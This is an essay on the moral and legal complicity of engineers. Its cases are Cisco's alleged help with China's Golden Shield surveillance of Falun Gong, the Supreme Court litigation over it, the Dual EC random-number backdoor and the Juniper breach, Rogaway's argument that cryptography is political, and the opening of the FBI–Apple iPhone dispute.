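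Cisco then provided a library of "signatures", patterns of internet activity typical of Falun Gong, that the system used to identify individual users. It linked these users to databases holding a lifetime profile of each practitioner, including records of interrogations and "treatments". Engineers in San Jose analysed the network to make it more efficient and widen its scope. One upgrade could detect the pictures that practitioners liked to email each other. Cisco also put new signatures into its regular software updates and trained the police and agents of Office 610, the Party body in charge of suppressing Falun Gong.

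Thirteen of the plaintiffs were Chinese nationals and one, Charles Lee, was an American citizen. They described beatings with steel rods, electric shocks, sleep deprivation and violent force-feeding. Many said interrogators used information from the Golden Shield during these sessions. Wang Weiyu, for example, said his captors had learned about his wife from the system and threatened her safety.

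The plaintiffs also had to show what Cisco knew, and much of their case relied on the word *douzheng*. They translated it as "violent struggle" and said the Party used the term for campaigns of persecution and torture. A Cisco presentation allegedly listed the *douzheng* of Falun Gong among the key purposes of the Golden Shield, and one of the company's software engineers allegedly called it a "major purpose" of the software. Shareholders proposed resolutions about abuses abroad in seven of the years from 2002 to 2010. The US State Department had reported the detention and torture of practitioners every year since 1999.

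### Cisco's denial and the company's documents

Cisco "vigorously disputes those allegations," its lawyer told the Supreme Court, according to Sherman's (2026) Associated Press (AP) report, *Supreme Court hears case on Cisco's alleged role in China's persecution*. The company says that it is committed to human rights and that suits like this one could punish American firms for legally exporting off-the-shelf products.

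The AP's investigation of American technology in Chinese policing, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), drew on tens of thousands of pages of corporate and government documents and more than 100 interviews. Leaked documents had already shown in 2008 that Cisco saw the Golden Shield as a sales opportunity and had quoted a Chinese official calling Falun Gong an "evil cult". The AP reviewed a presentation from the same year in which Cisco said its products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web. Sherman adds that other Cisco presentations described such material as a "threat" and showed that the company had built out a national information system to track believers.

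These documents make it hard to believe that Cisco was selling ordinary routers without ever asking what its customer wanted. But the 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is a sales claim about finding web pages. A censor needs to do that, but it doesn't identify the people who wrote the pages. The presentations about tracking believers come much closer to what the plaintiffs alleged. Still, none of the Cisco documents that the AP describes mentions torture, and the most detailed papers the AP obtained, a set of classified Chinese blueprints, concern IBM's work with a Chinese defence contractor.

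### Three people at Cisco

Suppose the allegations are true, and consider three hypothetical employees. An executive meets Chinese officials, hears what they want and approves the bid. A sales engineer, tailoring the product to the customer, writes the Falun Gong signatures. A programmer works on the software that moves data through Cisco's routers. Hospitals, banks and phone companies worldwide use her code, and so do the Chinese police, but she has never heard of the Golden Shield.

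Most people would blame the executive and the sales engineer and let the programmer off. Philosophers disagree about why.

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, thinks that people can be complicit in a harm without making any difference to it. Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that Kutz started from a version of the problem of many hands, in which a group does very serious harm but each member can truthfully say that they made no difference to it and couldn't have controlled it. One of Kutz's examples is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, where thousands of airmen took part and the city would still have burned if any one of them had not. Kutz's answer is that anyone who intentionally does their part in a joint project shares the blame for what the group does, whatever their own part added.

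On this view the sales engineer can't excuse himself by saying that a colleague would have written the same signatures. He can still argue that the project he shared with the police was building a network, and that what the police did to people in custody was a separate project. That argument would be reasonable from someone who had installed the cables, but it is weak from someone who writes software to pick out members of a banned religion for a database with a field for their "treatments". It is even weaker from the executive who offered Cisco's help with the *douzheng*.

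The programmer intends to do her part in making routers, and on the most natural reading of Kutz, that is the only project she has joined. But she also intentionally does her part in Cisco's business, which includes the Golden Shield. If that were enough to make her complicit, the cook in the company canteen would be complicit too. Kutz's account therefore needs some limit on how much of an employer's activity a worker counts as joining, and it's not obvious where that limit should be.

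John Gardner's *Complicity and causality* rejects the idea that a wrong can come into the world through me without my having made any difference to it, an idea close to what Glover called the Solzhenitsyn principle. For Gardner, accomplices contribute causally just as the main wrongdoers do, but they contribute *through* what the main wrongdoers do. The sales engineer contributes in this way when the engineer's signatures lead the police to a practitioner and the police then torture her.

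Kutz and Gardner agree that the sales engineer is complicit if the police use his signatures. If the police never install them because a rival's product works better, Gardner holds that he is not complicit in the torture, though we may think badly of him for trying to help. On Kutz's view he may still be complicit, because he did his part in the project and it went ahead. The same goes for an executive who flies to Beijing to shake hands on a deal that others have already signed.

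The programmer poses the opposite problem for Gardner. Her code carried the police's data, so she contributed causally, arguably in more cases than the sales engineer did. Gardner treats causation as necessary but not sufficient for complicity, so something else must excuse the programmer, presumably that she didn't know.

Gardner's requirement need not excuse someone who could easily be replaced, because, as Thompson argued, an act can be a cause even if a substitute was standing by. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement*, which defends the causal requirement against Kutz, argues more generally that he and others oversimplify how causing an event relates to whether it would have happened anyway. If that is right, the sales engineer contributed to the arrests even if his refusal would have prevented none of them. Bazargan-Forward takes a middle position in *Complicity*. He thinks that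 ordinary causation can explain the standard cases, but that in a few others we are answerable for other people's acts because of how our agency is related to theirs.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, whose framework Reagle applied to technology, treat complicity as a matter of degree. They ask how essential the help was, what the helper knew, and how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's aim. Their formula for blame adds a term for the shared aim to the product of responsibility, badness and contribution:

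R × B × C + R × S,

where R is the helper's responsibility (which depends on acting freely and knowingly), B the badness of the wrong, C the contribution and S the shared aim. The table applies their questions to the three employees.

| | How essential was the help? | What did the helper know? | Did the helper share the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive** | He could have kept the whole company out of the bidding. | What the customer wanted, and the public reports of torture | Perhaps, or he may have wanted only the contract |
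| **Sales engineer** | He made the product able to find practitioners. | That the police were looking for practitioners, and probably what happened to them | He wanted the search to succeed, though not necessarily the torture |
| **Router programmer** | She wrote code that every customer uses. | Nothing about the contract | No |

R multiplies everything else, so the programmer's ignorance reduces her blame to zero, provided she had no reason to ask. If she reads about the leaked documents in 2008 and changes nothing, R is no longer zero, but C is still very small. The sales engineer who cares only about his commission has an S of zero, which removes the second half of the sum but not the first. Lepora and Goodin therefore don't excuse suppliers for being indifferent. They require only that the help would have been indispensable in some realistic course of events, not that it actually was,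 so a willing colleague makes little difference here either.

This account seems the most useful of the three for engineers, mainly because it allows for someone being only a little complicit. Its weakness is that nobody has units for R, B, C or S, and two people who agree about all the facts could still give them different values.

### Substantial help

Courts can't find a defendant slightly complicit in this way, so they set one threshold for the help the defendant gave and another for the defendant's state of mind.

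Both sides in the Cisco case accepted that the help must have had a substantial effect on the crime. Cisco argued that it must also have been "specifically directed" at the crime. The company relied on a 2013 judgment of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but the tribunal rejected that requirement in 2014, and the Ninth Circuit followed the later ruling.

Cisco also argued that the police could have used its tools lawfully, but the Ninth Circuit judges rejected this dual-use defence. After the Second World War, a British military tribunal convicted the owner of a chemical company and his second-in-command of supplying Zyklon B to the SS, who used it for mass murder. Zyklon B was a delousing agent, and selling it would have been legal in another context. A court for Sierra Leone later upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, whose help to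 rebel forces had included satellite phones. That court held that the effect of the help matters, rather than the kind of help. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the police had used the Golden Shield for some legitimate policing, but thought this did not make Cisco's help with the persecution any less substantial.

The judges add up everything a defendant contributed instead of testing each act separately. This avoids the problem of many hands when the defendant is a company, because the signatures, the training and the updates all count. It would not avoid the problem in a case against one programmer, because only her own work would count.

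The Ninth Circuit also reasoned that Cisco's help mattered more because China had no equivalent technology at the time. That brings in something like the counterfactual effect, which the philosophers' tests mostly leave out. Some of the AP's evidence supports the court. Valentin Weber, who studied how Chinese police used American technology, told Kang that China's own capability had been "close to zero".

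But Weber was talking about American technology as a whole. IBM and Oracle also won orders for the Golden Shield, and German, Japanese and Korean firms had a smaller role in Chinese surveillance. If Cisco alone had refused, one of these companies would probably have taken at least part of the work. If all the American companies had refused, the police might have had to wait years. When the flow of American technology slowed sharply from 2019, Chinese companies already had a foundation to build on. A refusal in 2001 would have achieved more than one in 2019, but a refusal by a single sales engineer would probably have achieved very little in either year.

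Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, uses the example of a gun trader to object that criminal law allows courts to convict accomplices of crimes they did not commit. Cisco faced a civil claim for damages rather than a prosecution, but the same objection applies. One could hold that a company that sells surveillance tools to torturers is guilty of a serious wrong, but that the wrong is reckless selling rather than torture.

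### Knowledge or purpose

American courts disagreed about what state of mind liability requires. The Ninth Circuit held that knowledge is enough, as the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama had before it. Under this standard, a supplier is liable if it knows, or is aware of a substantial likelihood, that its help will assist a crime, even if it does not know exactly which crime. The appeals courts based in New York and Virginia required purpose, meaning the supplier must act in order to bring the crime about.

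American judges could apply an international rule in these suits only if countries accepted it universally, which favors requiring purpose rather than knowledge. Every authority agrees that someone who helps a crime on purpose is guilty of aiding it, but they don't all agree about someone who only knows that their help will contribute to it. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires that the helper act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. The practical argument for requiring purpose is that any company that sells computers to the police of a repressive state knows that some officers will probably misuse them. If knowledge is enough for liability, the company's lawyers may tell it to stop selling to that country altogether, including to the traffic police.

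The Ninth Circuit answered the legal argument by reviewing the cases. The major tribunals after the Second World War had used the knowledge standard, and one acquitted executives over sales of poison gas because the evidence did not show that they knew what the gas was for. Nearly all later international tribunals had used the same standard. The court regarded the Rome Statute's wording as a political compromise, and under the treaty's own terms it should not be read as a statement of the wider law. The treaty also does not define "purpose", which could mean the helper's only purpose, the main one, or one that a court infers from what the helper knew would happen.

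The choice between the purpose and knowledge standards matters for the sales engineer, who would be just as happy with his commission if the police installed the system and never arrested anybody. He is liable under the knowledge standard but not under a strict reading of purpose. The Ninth Circuit thought that Cisco would probably be liable even under the purpose test, because it had allegedly tailored its products to the persecution and would not have won the contracts otherwise. This argument is partly persuasive. Someone who has to help the police find practitioners in order to get paid does intend the police to find them. But he needn't intend the police to torture them afterwards, and a strict judge could find him not liable on that ground.

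The knowledge standard also has a gap, because it protects companies that deliberately avoid learning how their products are used. If Cisco tailored its system as alleged, it could hardly claim ignorance. That claim is easier for a cloud supplier that cannot see what its customer stores, as with Microsoft and the Israeli military's archive of phone calls.

### From dismissal to the Supreme Court

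The plaintiffs sued under two statutes. The thirteen Chinese plaintiffs used the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in federal courts over wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". Lee sued two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which lets victims sue an individual who "subjects" someone to torture under the authority of a foreign government. The executives were Chambers and Fredy Cheung, a vice president of Cisco China.

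A federal judge in California, Edward Davila, dismissed the whole case in 2014. He found too little connection between the abuses and the United States. He also found that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that Cisco's help had a substantial effect, or that the company knew it would contribute to violations of international law. On Lee's claim, he held that the torture statute doesn't cover accomplices.

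The Ninth Circuit revived most of the case in July 2023. It let the claims against Cisco proceed because much of the alleged work had taken place in San Jose. It did not revive the Alien Tort Statute claims against Chambers and Cheung, because the plaintiffs hadn't tied their conduct closely enough to the United States, but it restored Lee's torture claim against them. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Allows Human Rights Claims Against Cisco to Proceed* took the ruling as a sign that the Alien Tort Statute might still be usable. Morgan Christen, one of the three judges, dissented in part. She praised her colleagues' analysis of aiding and abetting but would not have applied it here, because a court would have to find that the Chinese authorities had broken international law, which could seriously affect relations between the two countries.

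Cisco asked the Supreme Court to consider three questions. In January 2026, in its order in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026), the Court agreed to consider the two about whether either statute allows suits for aiding and abetting at all. It did not take up the third, which was whether knowledge is enough for liability or purpose is required.

The Supreme Court ruled for Cisco on 23 June 2026 in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al*, with Justice Amy Coney Barrett writing for the majority. The vote on the Alien Tort Statute was six to three, and the ruling went well beyond aiding and abetting. In 2004 the Court had said that judges might occasionally allow new kinds of claim under the statute if the international rule was clear enough and allowing the claim seemed prudent. Barrett wrote that judges may never do so. She reasoned that the statute gives courts the power to hear cases,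 but Congress must create any right to sue, and that suits of this kind nearly always touch on foreign policy. Without a right to sue over the torture itself, the plaintiffs could not sue anyone for helping with it.

The majority held that the word "subjects" in the torture statute does not cover aiding and abetting. It reasoned that to subject people to torture is to cause them to undergo it, and an accomplice may be one or more steps removed. The vote on this part was eight to one because Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan, who dissented on the older statute, agreed with the result, though not with all of the majority's reasoning.

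Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented on both. She accused the majority of overruling the 2004 decision without admitting it. The majority had left in place three kinds of claim listed by the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone: piracy, violating a safe conduct (a guarantee of safe passage) and infringing the rights of ambassadors. She argued that judges had found these in international law too, and could do the same for torture. She doubted that the suit would harm relations with China, since Congress and several administrations had already condemned its treatment of Falun Gong. She also did not think that such suits were out of control. One study had counted only 300 in the statute's history up to 2022.

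On the torture statute, she gave examples of people who, in her view, subject others to torture without touching them. One is a company that equips the torture chamber. Another, much closer to the Golden Shield, is an informant who passes on a victim's personal details so that the torturer can exploit them. The majority answered that Congress could easily have written "aids and abets" into the statute but had not.

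Neither side decided whether Cisco was complicit. No court had tested the evidence, and the majority's reasons would apply whether Cisco had done everything the plaintiffs alleged or none of it. Cisco won, but the justices did not find that its conduct was acceptable, or even that its help was insubstantial. According to Sotomayor, Cisco did not dispute before the Supreme Court that international law recognises liability for aiding and abetting, but it did dispute whether victims could enforce that liability through a lawsuit like this one.

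### The routes that remain

White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*, a law firm's briefing, summarizes the result as barring such claims under both statutes. The three historical claims survive, but they don't help someone the police tracked down through software. Torture victims can still sue the individual who tortured them or ordered it, but that is now very unlikely to include an engineer who only supplied the tools.

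Congress could change this by adding a few words to the torture statute. It could also tighten export controls, which would stop a sale instead of compensating people for it afterwards. Sanctions experts told the AP that the rules have long lagged behind the technology. The ban on selling policing equipment to China, imposed after the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, does not account for newer general-purpose products.

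The Falun Gong plaintiffs had also brought claims under ordinary state law on injury and wrongful death, which the ruling did not address. Such claims face time limits and arguments about which country's law applies. The International Criminal Court can try individuals who help with crimes against humanity, but neither China nor the United States is a member, and the court's prosecutors have to meet the purpose standard.

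National courts elsewhere may be more promising. In 2021 French investigating judges brought preliminary charges of complicity in torture against executives of Amesys, which had sold Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya a system for monitoring internet traffic.

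## Dual EC: a backdoor in a public encryption standard

Dual EC is a method of generating random numbers, written by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and published in 2006 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards body. Whoever chose two of its constants could have kept a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that would let them break the encryption that relied on it. The Chinese police knew what they were buying from Cisco, but most people who bought products containing Dual EC did not know that the NSA had written it or that it could contain a backdoor. NIST withdrew its support in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the NSA's work.

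### What the random numbers are for

Encryption software needs numbers that nobody else can guess. When a browser connects to a bank, each side generates random numbers and uses some of them to work out the secret key that encrypts the rest of the conversation. Each side also sends some random numbers unencrypted, to make every session different. An eavesdropper who can predict the secret numbers can work out the key and read everything without breaking the encryption itself.

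*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) explains that a computer can gather only a little true randomness, so it uses a fixed procedure, called a pseudorandom number generator, to stretch this into a long series of numbers. The generator keeps a hidden number called its state and updates it as it goes. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output. Eavesdroppers see some of the outputs, so it must be impossible to work back from an output to the state.

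### A version small enough to check by hand

Dual EC uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a curve with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding *s* copies of Q together gives the point *s*Q, which is easy to calculate. But there is no publicly known practical way to work out *s* from Q and *s*Q when *s* is very large.

The same trick works with powers of whole numbers if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Here 5 stands for Q and 10 for P. When the state is *s*, the toy generator outputs the remainder of 5^*s*, then replaces the state with the remainder of 10^*s*.

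The person who picked 5 and 10 knows that 5³ leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 23, since 125 = 5 × 23 + 10. The secret number is the exponent, 3. Suppose the state is 18, and an eavesdropper knows the secret number but not the state.

| | What the device does | What the eavesdropper does |
|---|---|---|
| **First output, sent in the open** | 5^18 leaves 6 | Sees the 6 |
| **New state** | 10^18 leaves 9 | Cubes the 6: 216 leaves 9 |
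| **Second output, used as a secret key** | 5^9 leaves 11 | Calculates the same 11 |

You can check the large powers by hand. The square 5² leaves a remainder of 2, so 5^18 leaves the same remainder as 2^9, which is 512 and leaves 6. The square 10² leaves 8, so 10^18 leaves the same remainder as 8^9. Since 8³ is also 512, 8^9 leaves the same remainder as 6³.

Cubing works because (5^*s*)³ is the same as (5³)^*s*, which leaves the same remainder as 10^*s*, the next state. In Dual EC the secret is the number *d* for which P = *d*Q. The output is the x-coordinate of *s*Q, from which the holder of *d* can recover the point and multiply it:

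*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P.

The x-coordinate of *s*P is the next state.

Anyone could find the secret in the toy example by trying 5, 5² and 5³, but trying every *d* on a real curve would take far too long. The real generator also drops 16 bits of each output, so someone who knows *d* must test up to 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

The designers could have prevented this by using a fixed procedure to derive the points from published text, so that nobody could know *d*. Dropping many more bits from each output would also have worked. Without one of these precautions, users can't tell from the points themselves whether someone knows *d*.

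### From a committee to a standard

X9, an American banking-standards group, began work on a standard for random number generators in 1998. It made little progress until 2003, when it added Dual EC. That year the United States also objected to a draft international standard that 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved, and offered a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard containing Dual EC in 2005.

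In October 2004, NIST cryptographer John Kelsey emailed Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a workshop that summer, to ask where Q came from. Johnson answered that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key, and that private key opens the backdoor. He wrote that the designers could have generated Q by an open method, but "NSA kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

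According to Kelsey, the Microsoft cryptographer Niels Ferguson reported the attack to the standards group in 2005. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". NIST kept the points and added instructions for generating others, but it advised users not to do so and would certify only products that used the NSA's.

In the spring of 2006, academic cryptographers found a separate fault. Kristian Gjøsteen in Norway, and then Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko in the Netherlands, showed that the outputs were biased, with some values more likely than others. The obvious remedy was to drop more bits of each output, which would also have closed the backdoor. NIST published the standard that June without fixing the bias.

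Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow repeated the warning to a wider audience in August 2007, in a short talk at Crypto, the field's main annual conference. They spoke only of the "possibility" of a backdoor. The security writer Bruce Schneier then advised readers of *Wired* not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, or ever would, and it did not withdraw Dual EC. Most cryptographers outside government assumed that nobody would use it after that.

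### What came out in 2013

In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had written the standard, pushed it on ISO, and privately called the effort "a challenge in finesse". Within days NIST told everyone to stop using Dual EC, and it removed the algorithm from its standard in 2015.

Dual EC remained in use after 2007. RSA Security, one of the best-known companies in the business, had made it the default generator in BSAFE, a toolkit that other developers build into their products. Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, reported for Reuters that RSA had received $10 million in a deal that set this default, more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. RSA replied that it had never entered into a contract with the intention of weakening its products. According to ASIS's *RSA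 Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014), the company's chairman later said that its work with the NSA had been on the public record for nearly a decade. RSA did not deny the payment in either statement, but the evidence for it comes from two unnamed people familiar with the contract.

NIST's staff and records show that the NSA supplied both the algorithm and the points. Mathematically, whoever made the points could have kept *d*. But nobody has published *d*, and there is no public proof that the NSA kept or used it. Project Bullrun, a website about Dual EC run by researchers, does not try to settle whether the algorithm's designers intended a backdoor. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who took part in the review published by NIST (2014), thought it "highly likely" that they did.

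Felten's inference seems sound. The NSA had rejected the open method of choosing Q and stopped Johnson from talking about it, and one of the leaked documents describes a programme to influence standards and insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. Richard George, a former technical director on the NSA's defensive side, gave an innocent explanation in 2014, saying that the agency wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so ugly and slow. If Menn's sources are right, the agency also paid a company to make the generator the default, which is hard to reconcile with George's explanation.

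George also said that nobody had taken up his challenge to generate their own points and show that the attack worked in real life. A team that included Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen had posted such a demonstration a month earlier. They put points with a known *d* into several widely used encryption libraries and attacked the resulting connections on a small cluster of 16 processors. The attack took less than three seconds on one version of BSAFE and about an hour on another.

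### Juniper and "nobody but us"

In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software on devices that companies and federal agencies used to run private networks over the internet. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reverse-engineered dozens of versions of the software to find out what had happened (*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, 2018).

Juniper had added Dual EC in October 2008, more than a year after the warning at Crypto. It used its own Q and meant to hide Dual EC's output from eavesdroppers by passing it through a second generator, but a programming error kept the second generator from running. In the same release, Juniper lengthened the random labels that its devices sent unencrypted, from 20 bytes to 32. This exposed enough output for anyone who knew the *d* for Juniper's Q to recover the generator's state and decrypt some of the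 traffic. Perhaps nobody knew that *d*, but Juniper would not say how it had generated Q.

In 2012 somebody got into Juniper's source code and replaced that Q with another. Juniper shipped the altered software to its customers for more than three years. In 2015 it first repaired the software by restoring its old Q, and it agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

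The NSA calls a weakness that only it can use NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Defenders of such weaknesses argue that a backdoor doesn't harm ordinary users as long as the agency guards *d*, because criminals and foreign spies can't guess the number. Guessing *d* is indeed infeasible, but the intruders at Juniper didn't need to guess or steal anybody's *d*, because they could substitute a point whose *d* they presumably knew.

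As a defender might point out, intruders who could rewrite Juniper's source code could have planted a backdoor of their own, but they would have had to make many conspicuous changes. Swapping one constant for another left the output looking as random as before, so no test of the output could have exposed it. Juniper's own engineers had made the harder changes four years earlier, and as far as Checkoway and colleagues could tell, intruders had not helped them.

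Felten calls a trapdoor "pure" if it leaves users just as safe against everyone except its owner, and impure otherwise. He judged every suspected NSA trapdoor in NIST's standards to be impure. The Juniper case is good evidence for his view, even though the point that the intruders replaced was not the NSA's. A supporter of the NSA can still argue that the intelligence was worth the risk to others, but can't deny that risk.

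### Who knew, and who kept quiet

If the NSA's designers kept *d*, they knew everything relevant to judging their responsibility. They could have chosen Q openly and lost only the backdoor. If the agency's use of the backdoor was wrong, they were more complicit than Cisco's sales engineer, by the tests applied to Cisco's staff. An NSA mathematician might well deny that it was wrong, since intercepting foreign communications is the agency's job. But the agency must also protect the government's own systems, and its designers had to weigh these duties against each other without telling the people at risk.

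Kelsey is more sympathetic. In the notes on one of his drafts, he admitted to "really blowing smoke" about elliptic curves and asked for help from someone who understood them, perhaps from the NSA. He later said he hadn't seen why Johnson's answer mattered. By 2005, though, NIST knew about the attack. In *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, slides from December 2013, Kelsey recalled that it "didn't seem like a real threat". NIST's staff told the reviewers in 2014 that they had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. The second question is much easier to raise in a meeting because it doesn't accuse anyone of planting a trapdoor.

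In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015), Kelsey explained why NIST had not fixed the faults. NIST had relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked, played down outside criticism, and kept poor records. A committee member who championed Dual EC also wanted products already using it to meet the standard. These ordinary failings did not require anyone at NIST to want a backdoor.

Whether silence counts as a contribution depends on the silent person's job. A stranger who noticed the flaw and told nobody would not have helped anyone break encryption. But a committee member's job is to approve algorithms, and thousands of engineers who will never check the mathematics rely on that approval when they adopt one. If committee members approve an algorithm while keeping quiet about a serious doubt, they give it a reputation it hasn't earned, and that reputation is part of what makes the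 backdoor useful.

Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone, of the Canadian company Certicom, fall somewhere in between. They took part in the X9 discussions and had worked out the attack by January 2005, when Certicom applied for a patent on using the backdoor and preventing it. They apparently did not report it to the committee. Brown later said that he had tried to make the possibility public "at first quietly", through the patent and a comment in a 2006 paper, and had expected publicity to get the points withdrawn. The application went online in July 2006, a month after NIST's standard came out, but the people at risk were unlikely to look there, and it went generally unnoticed until December 2013.

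Menn interviewed a dozen current and former RSA employees, and most thought the company had been wrong to sign. Several said that government officials had misled it by presenting Dual EC as an advance in security. That is a fair excuse up to the warning at Crypto in August 2007. A company with RSA's expertise could hardly have missed that warning, so any ignorance afterward was negligent, yet Dual EC was still the default six years later. In the 1990s, RSA had helped lead the fight against an NSA plan to put a chip with a built-in government key into phones and computers.

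Other companies offered Dual EC as an option. More than 50 certified products included it, though NIST points out that this does not mean many people used it. Microsoft, whose researchers had given the warning, included it in one of its encryption libraries. One version of OpenSSL, a free library, also contained it, but a bug made the self-test fail whenever anyone turned Dual EC on, so probably nobody used it. On Gardner's view, whoever added it to OpenSSL was not complicit, because the work never affected a victim.

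Shumow and Ferguson gave a public warning, which the others could also have done. George's laboratory could hire someone else to do his work, but an employer can't undo a public warning that way, so the replaceability argument has little force against speaking up. Still, people can ignore a warning, as NIST, RSA and Juniper did.

The timing of objections probably mattered. Kelsey recalled that when the problem first came up, the obvious choice would have been to generate new points, but at least one vendor had already built the old ones into a product. NIST also told its reviewers that the Defense Department was already using the algorithm. A blunt objection in 2003, before there was much to replace, might have achieved more than the talk at Crypto did in 2007, though the NSA might still have got its way.

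### Rogaway's case that cryptography is political

Two weeks before Juniper's announcement, Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, told fellow cryptographers at a conference that they shared responsibility for failing to stop mass surveillance. In the accompanying essay, *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), he argues that cryptography "rearranges power" because it determines who can read, hide or control what, and that technical work therefore has political effects whether or not the people doing it intend any.

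One of Rogaway's examples is identity-based encryption, which lets people send a secret message using only the recipient's email address. This is convenient, but a central authority issues everybody's private key and so can read everybody's messages. Researchers call this authority the "private key generator", a name he thinks makes it sound like software instead of an institution that a government could pressure.

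His argument for responsibility has three premises. The work of scientists and engineers transforms society, it can do so for better or worse, and it is obscure enough that the public needs their help to judge it. He concludes that they must try to do good as well as avoid doing harm, and that part of this duty comes from belonging to a profession. Computer scientists outside cryptography turned the internet into a means of surveillance, but cryptographers have some ability to help undo that.

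Rogaway thinks his field has drifted away from this task. He compared two similarly cited papers from the early 1980s, David Chaum's on hiding who emails whom and Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali's on defining secure encryption. The ten most-cited papers that built on each appeared in entirely different places, and the main cryptography conferences took up only the second line of work. He also found that, among Crypto papers acknowledging outside funding from the US, the share naming the Defense Department rose from under 15% in 2000–2010 to 65% in 2012–2015.

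The first comparison shows that the field split, but not why, although Rogaway gives decent reasons to doubt that Chaum's problem was too vague for mathematicians. The funding figures show who paid but not whether the money changed anyone's conclusions. Rogaway believes funding changes which questions people ask, and he urges colleagues to think carefully before accepting it.

A reader commenting on *Moral Responsibility of Technologists*, a blog post about an interview with Rogaway, makes the familiar argument that a university will replace professors who don't bring in defence grants with others who do. Rogaway himself says that American weapons companies never had trouble recruiting. But he mainly wants researchers to take up neglected problems, and Glover's point about what the scientist would otherwise do applies here. Someone who leaves a crowded field to work on private messaging may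 contribute a lot, even if a colleague takes the grant. In *Reflecting on the moral character of cryptographic work*, the cryptographer alinush recalls that Rogaway's essay reassured him as a graduate student that secure messaging was worth exploring. He was already drawn to the subject, so even in his case the essay's effect is hard to measure.

Rogaway says that when a whole field neglects the social value of its work, the failure belongs to everyone and to no one in particular. This is the problem of many hands again, and Thompson would say that Rogaway gives up too early on finding who is responsible. Rogaway may be right about a whole discipline's choice of topics, but with Dual EC, we can name the people who asked about Q and the company that left the algorithm as the default.

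### Neutral science and lawful interception

Rogaway quotes the literary scholar Stanley Fish, who tells academics to do their own job, which he says is to interpret the world rather than change it, and not to confuse that job with saving the world. Rogaway answers that this might suit literary theory, but scientists and engineers change the world whether they mean to or not, and at public expense.

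The Dual EC case supports Fish more than Rogaway allows. Gjøsteen showed that the generator's output wasn't random enough, an objection that had nothing to do with surveillance. If NIST had applied its own technical requirements, it would have rejected Dual EC without anyone needing to suspect the NSA. Scientists known for judging mathematics on its merits alone are also harder for either side to dismiss. But such neutrality requires a willingness to offend a powerful colleague, which was missing at NIST. It also protects only the mathematics. Dual EC is merely slow and biased if its points are chosen honestly, and the choice of points was not a scientific question.

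James Comey, then the director of the FBI, argued for lawful interception in a 2014 speech that Rogaway summarises in order to attack. Police with a warrant can search a suspect's house, but encryption can prevent them from reading the suspect's messages even with a warrant. Murderers and terrorists use the same phones as everyone else. On this view, engineers who make messages unreadable to the courts are imposing a political choice that, in a democracy, belongs to voters and judges.

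Rogaway replies that Comey treats privacy as a private good and security as a public one, although a society needs privacy to tolerate dissent. He points to the FBI's own history under J. Edgar Hoover, when it spied mostly on people who had broken no law and used its recordings to try to drive Martin Luther King to suicide. He adds that privacy often improves security. These are good reasons to distrust unsupervised surveillance, but they don't explain why a judge should be unable to unlock a murderer's messages. Rogaway offers no way to weigh the cases that the police would fail to solve.

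Comey's argument doesn't justify Dual EC, even if it is sound. He wanted access that a court could order and the public could debate, as it did when the FBI openly asked a judge to make Apple write unlocking software, but no court supervised the choice of Q. The need for foreign intelligence is a better defense of the NSA, because that work requires secrecy. Foreign governments will avoid a product once they hear that it has a backdoor. But American companies and agencies also relied on Dual EC, and the secrecy kept them from protecting themselves.

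## Apple and the order to write unlocking software

In February 2016 the FBI asked a federal court to order Apple to write software that would help the bureau get into a locked iPhone. The request was public, unlike the possible backdoor in Dual EC, which most users hadn't been told about. Anyone could argue about it, including the engineers who would have to write the software, and some of them said they might refuse.

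### The phone

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people and injured 22 others in San Bernardino, California. Both died later that day in a shoot-out with the police. The FBI found an iPhone 5c in a car that Farook had used. The phone belonged to his employer, the county health department. The FBI had a warrant and the county's consent to search it, but didn't have Farook's passcode.

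A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possibilities, so a computer could quickly find it by trying them all. Apple's software prevents this by imposing delays after wrong guesses and, if the user has chosen that setting, by making the data permanently unreadable after ten of them. The FBI couldn't remove these limits itself, because an iPhone runs only software that carries Apple's digital signature. On 16 February Sheri Pym, a magistrate judge, ordered Apple to help by writing a version of its operating system without the limits, so that the FBI could guess the passcode.

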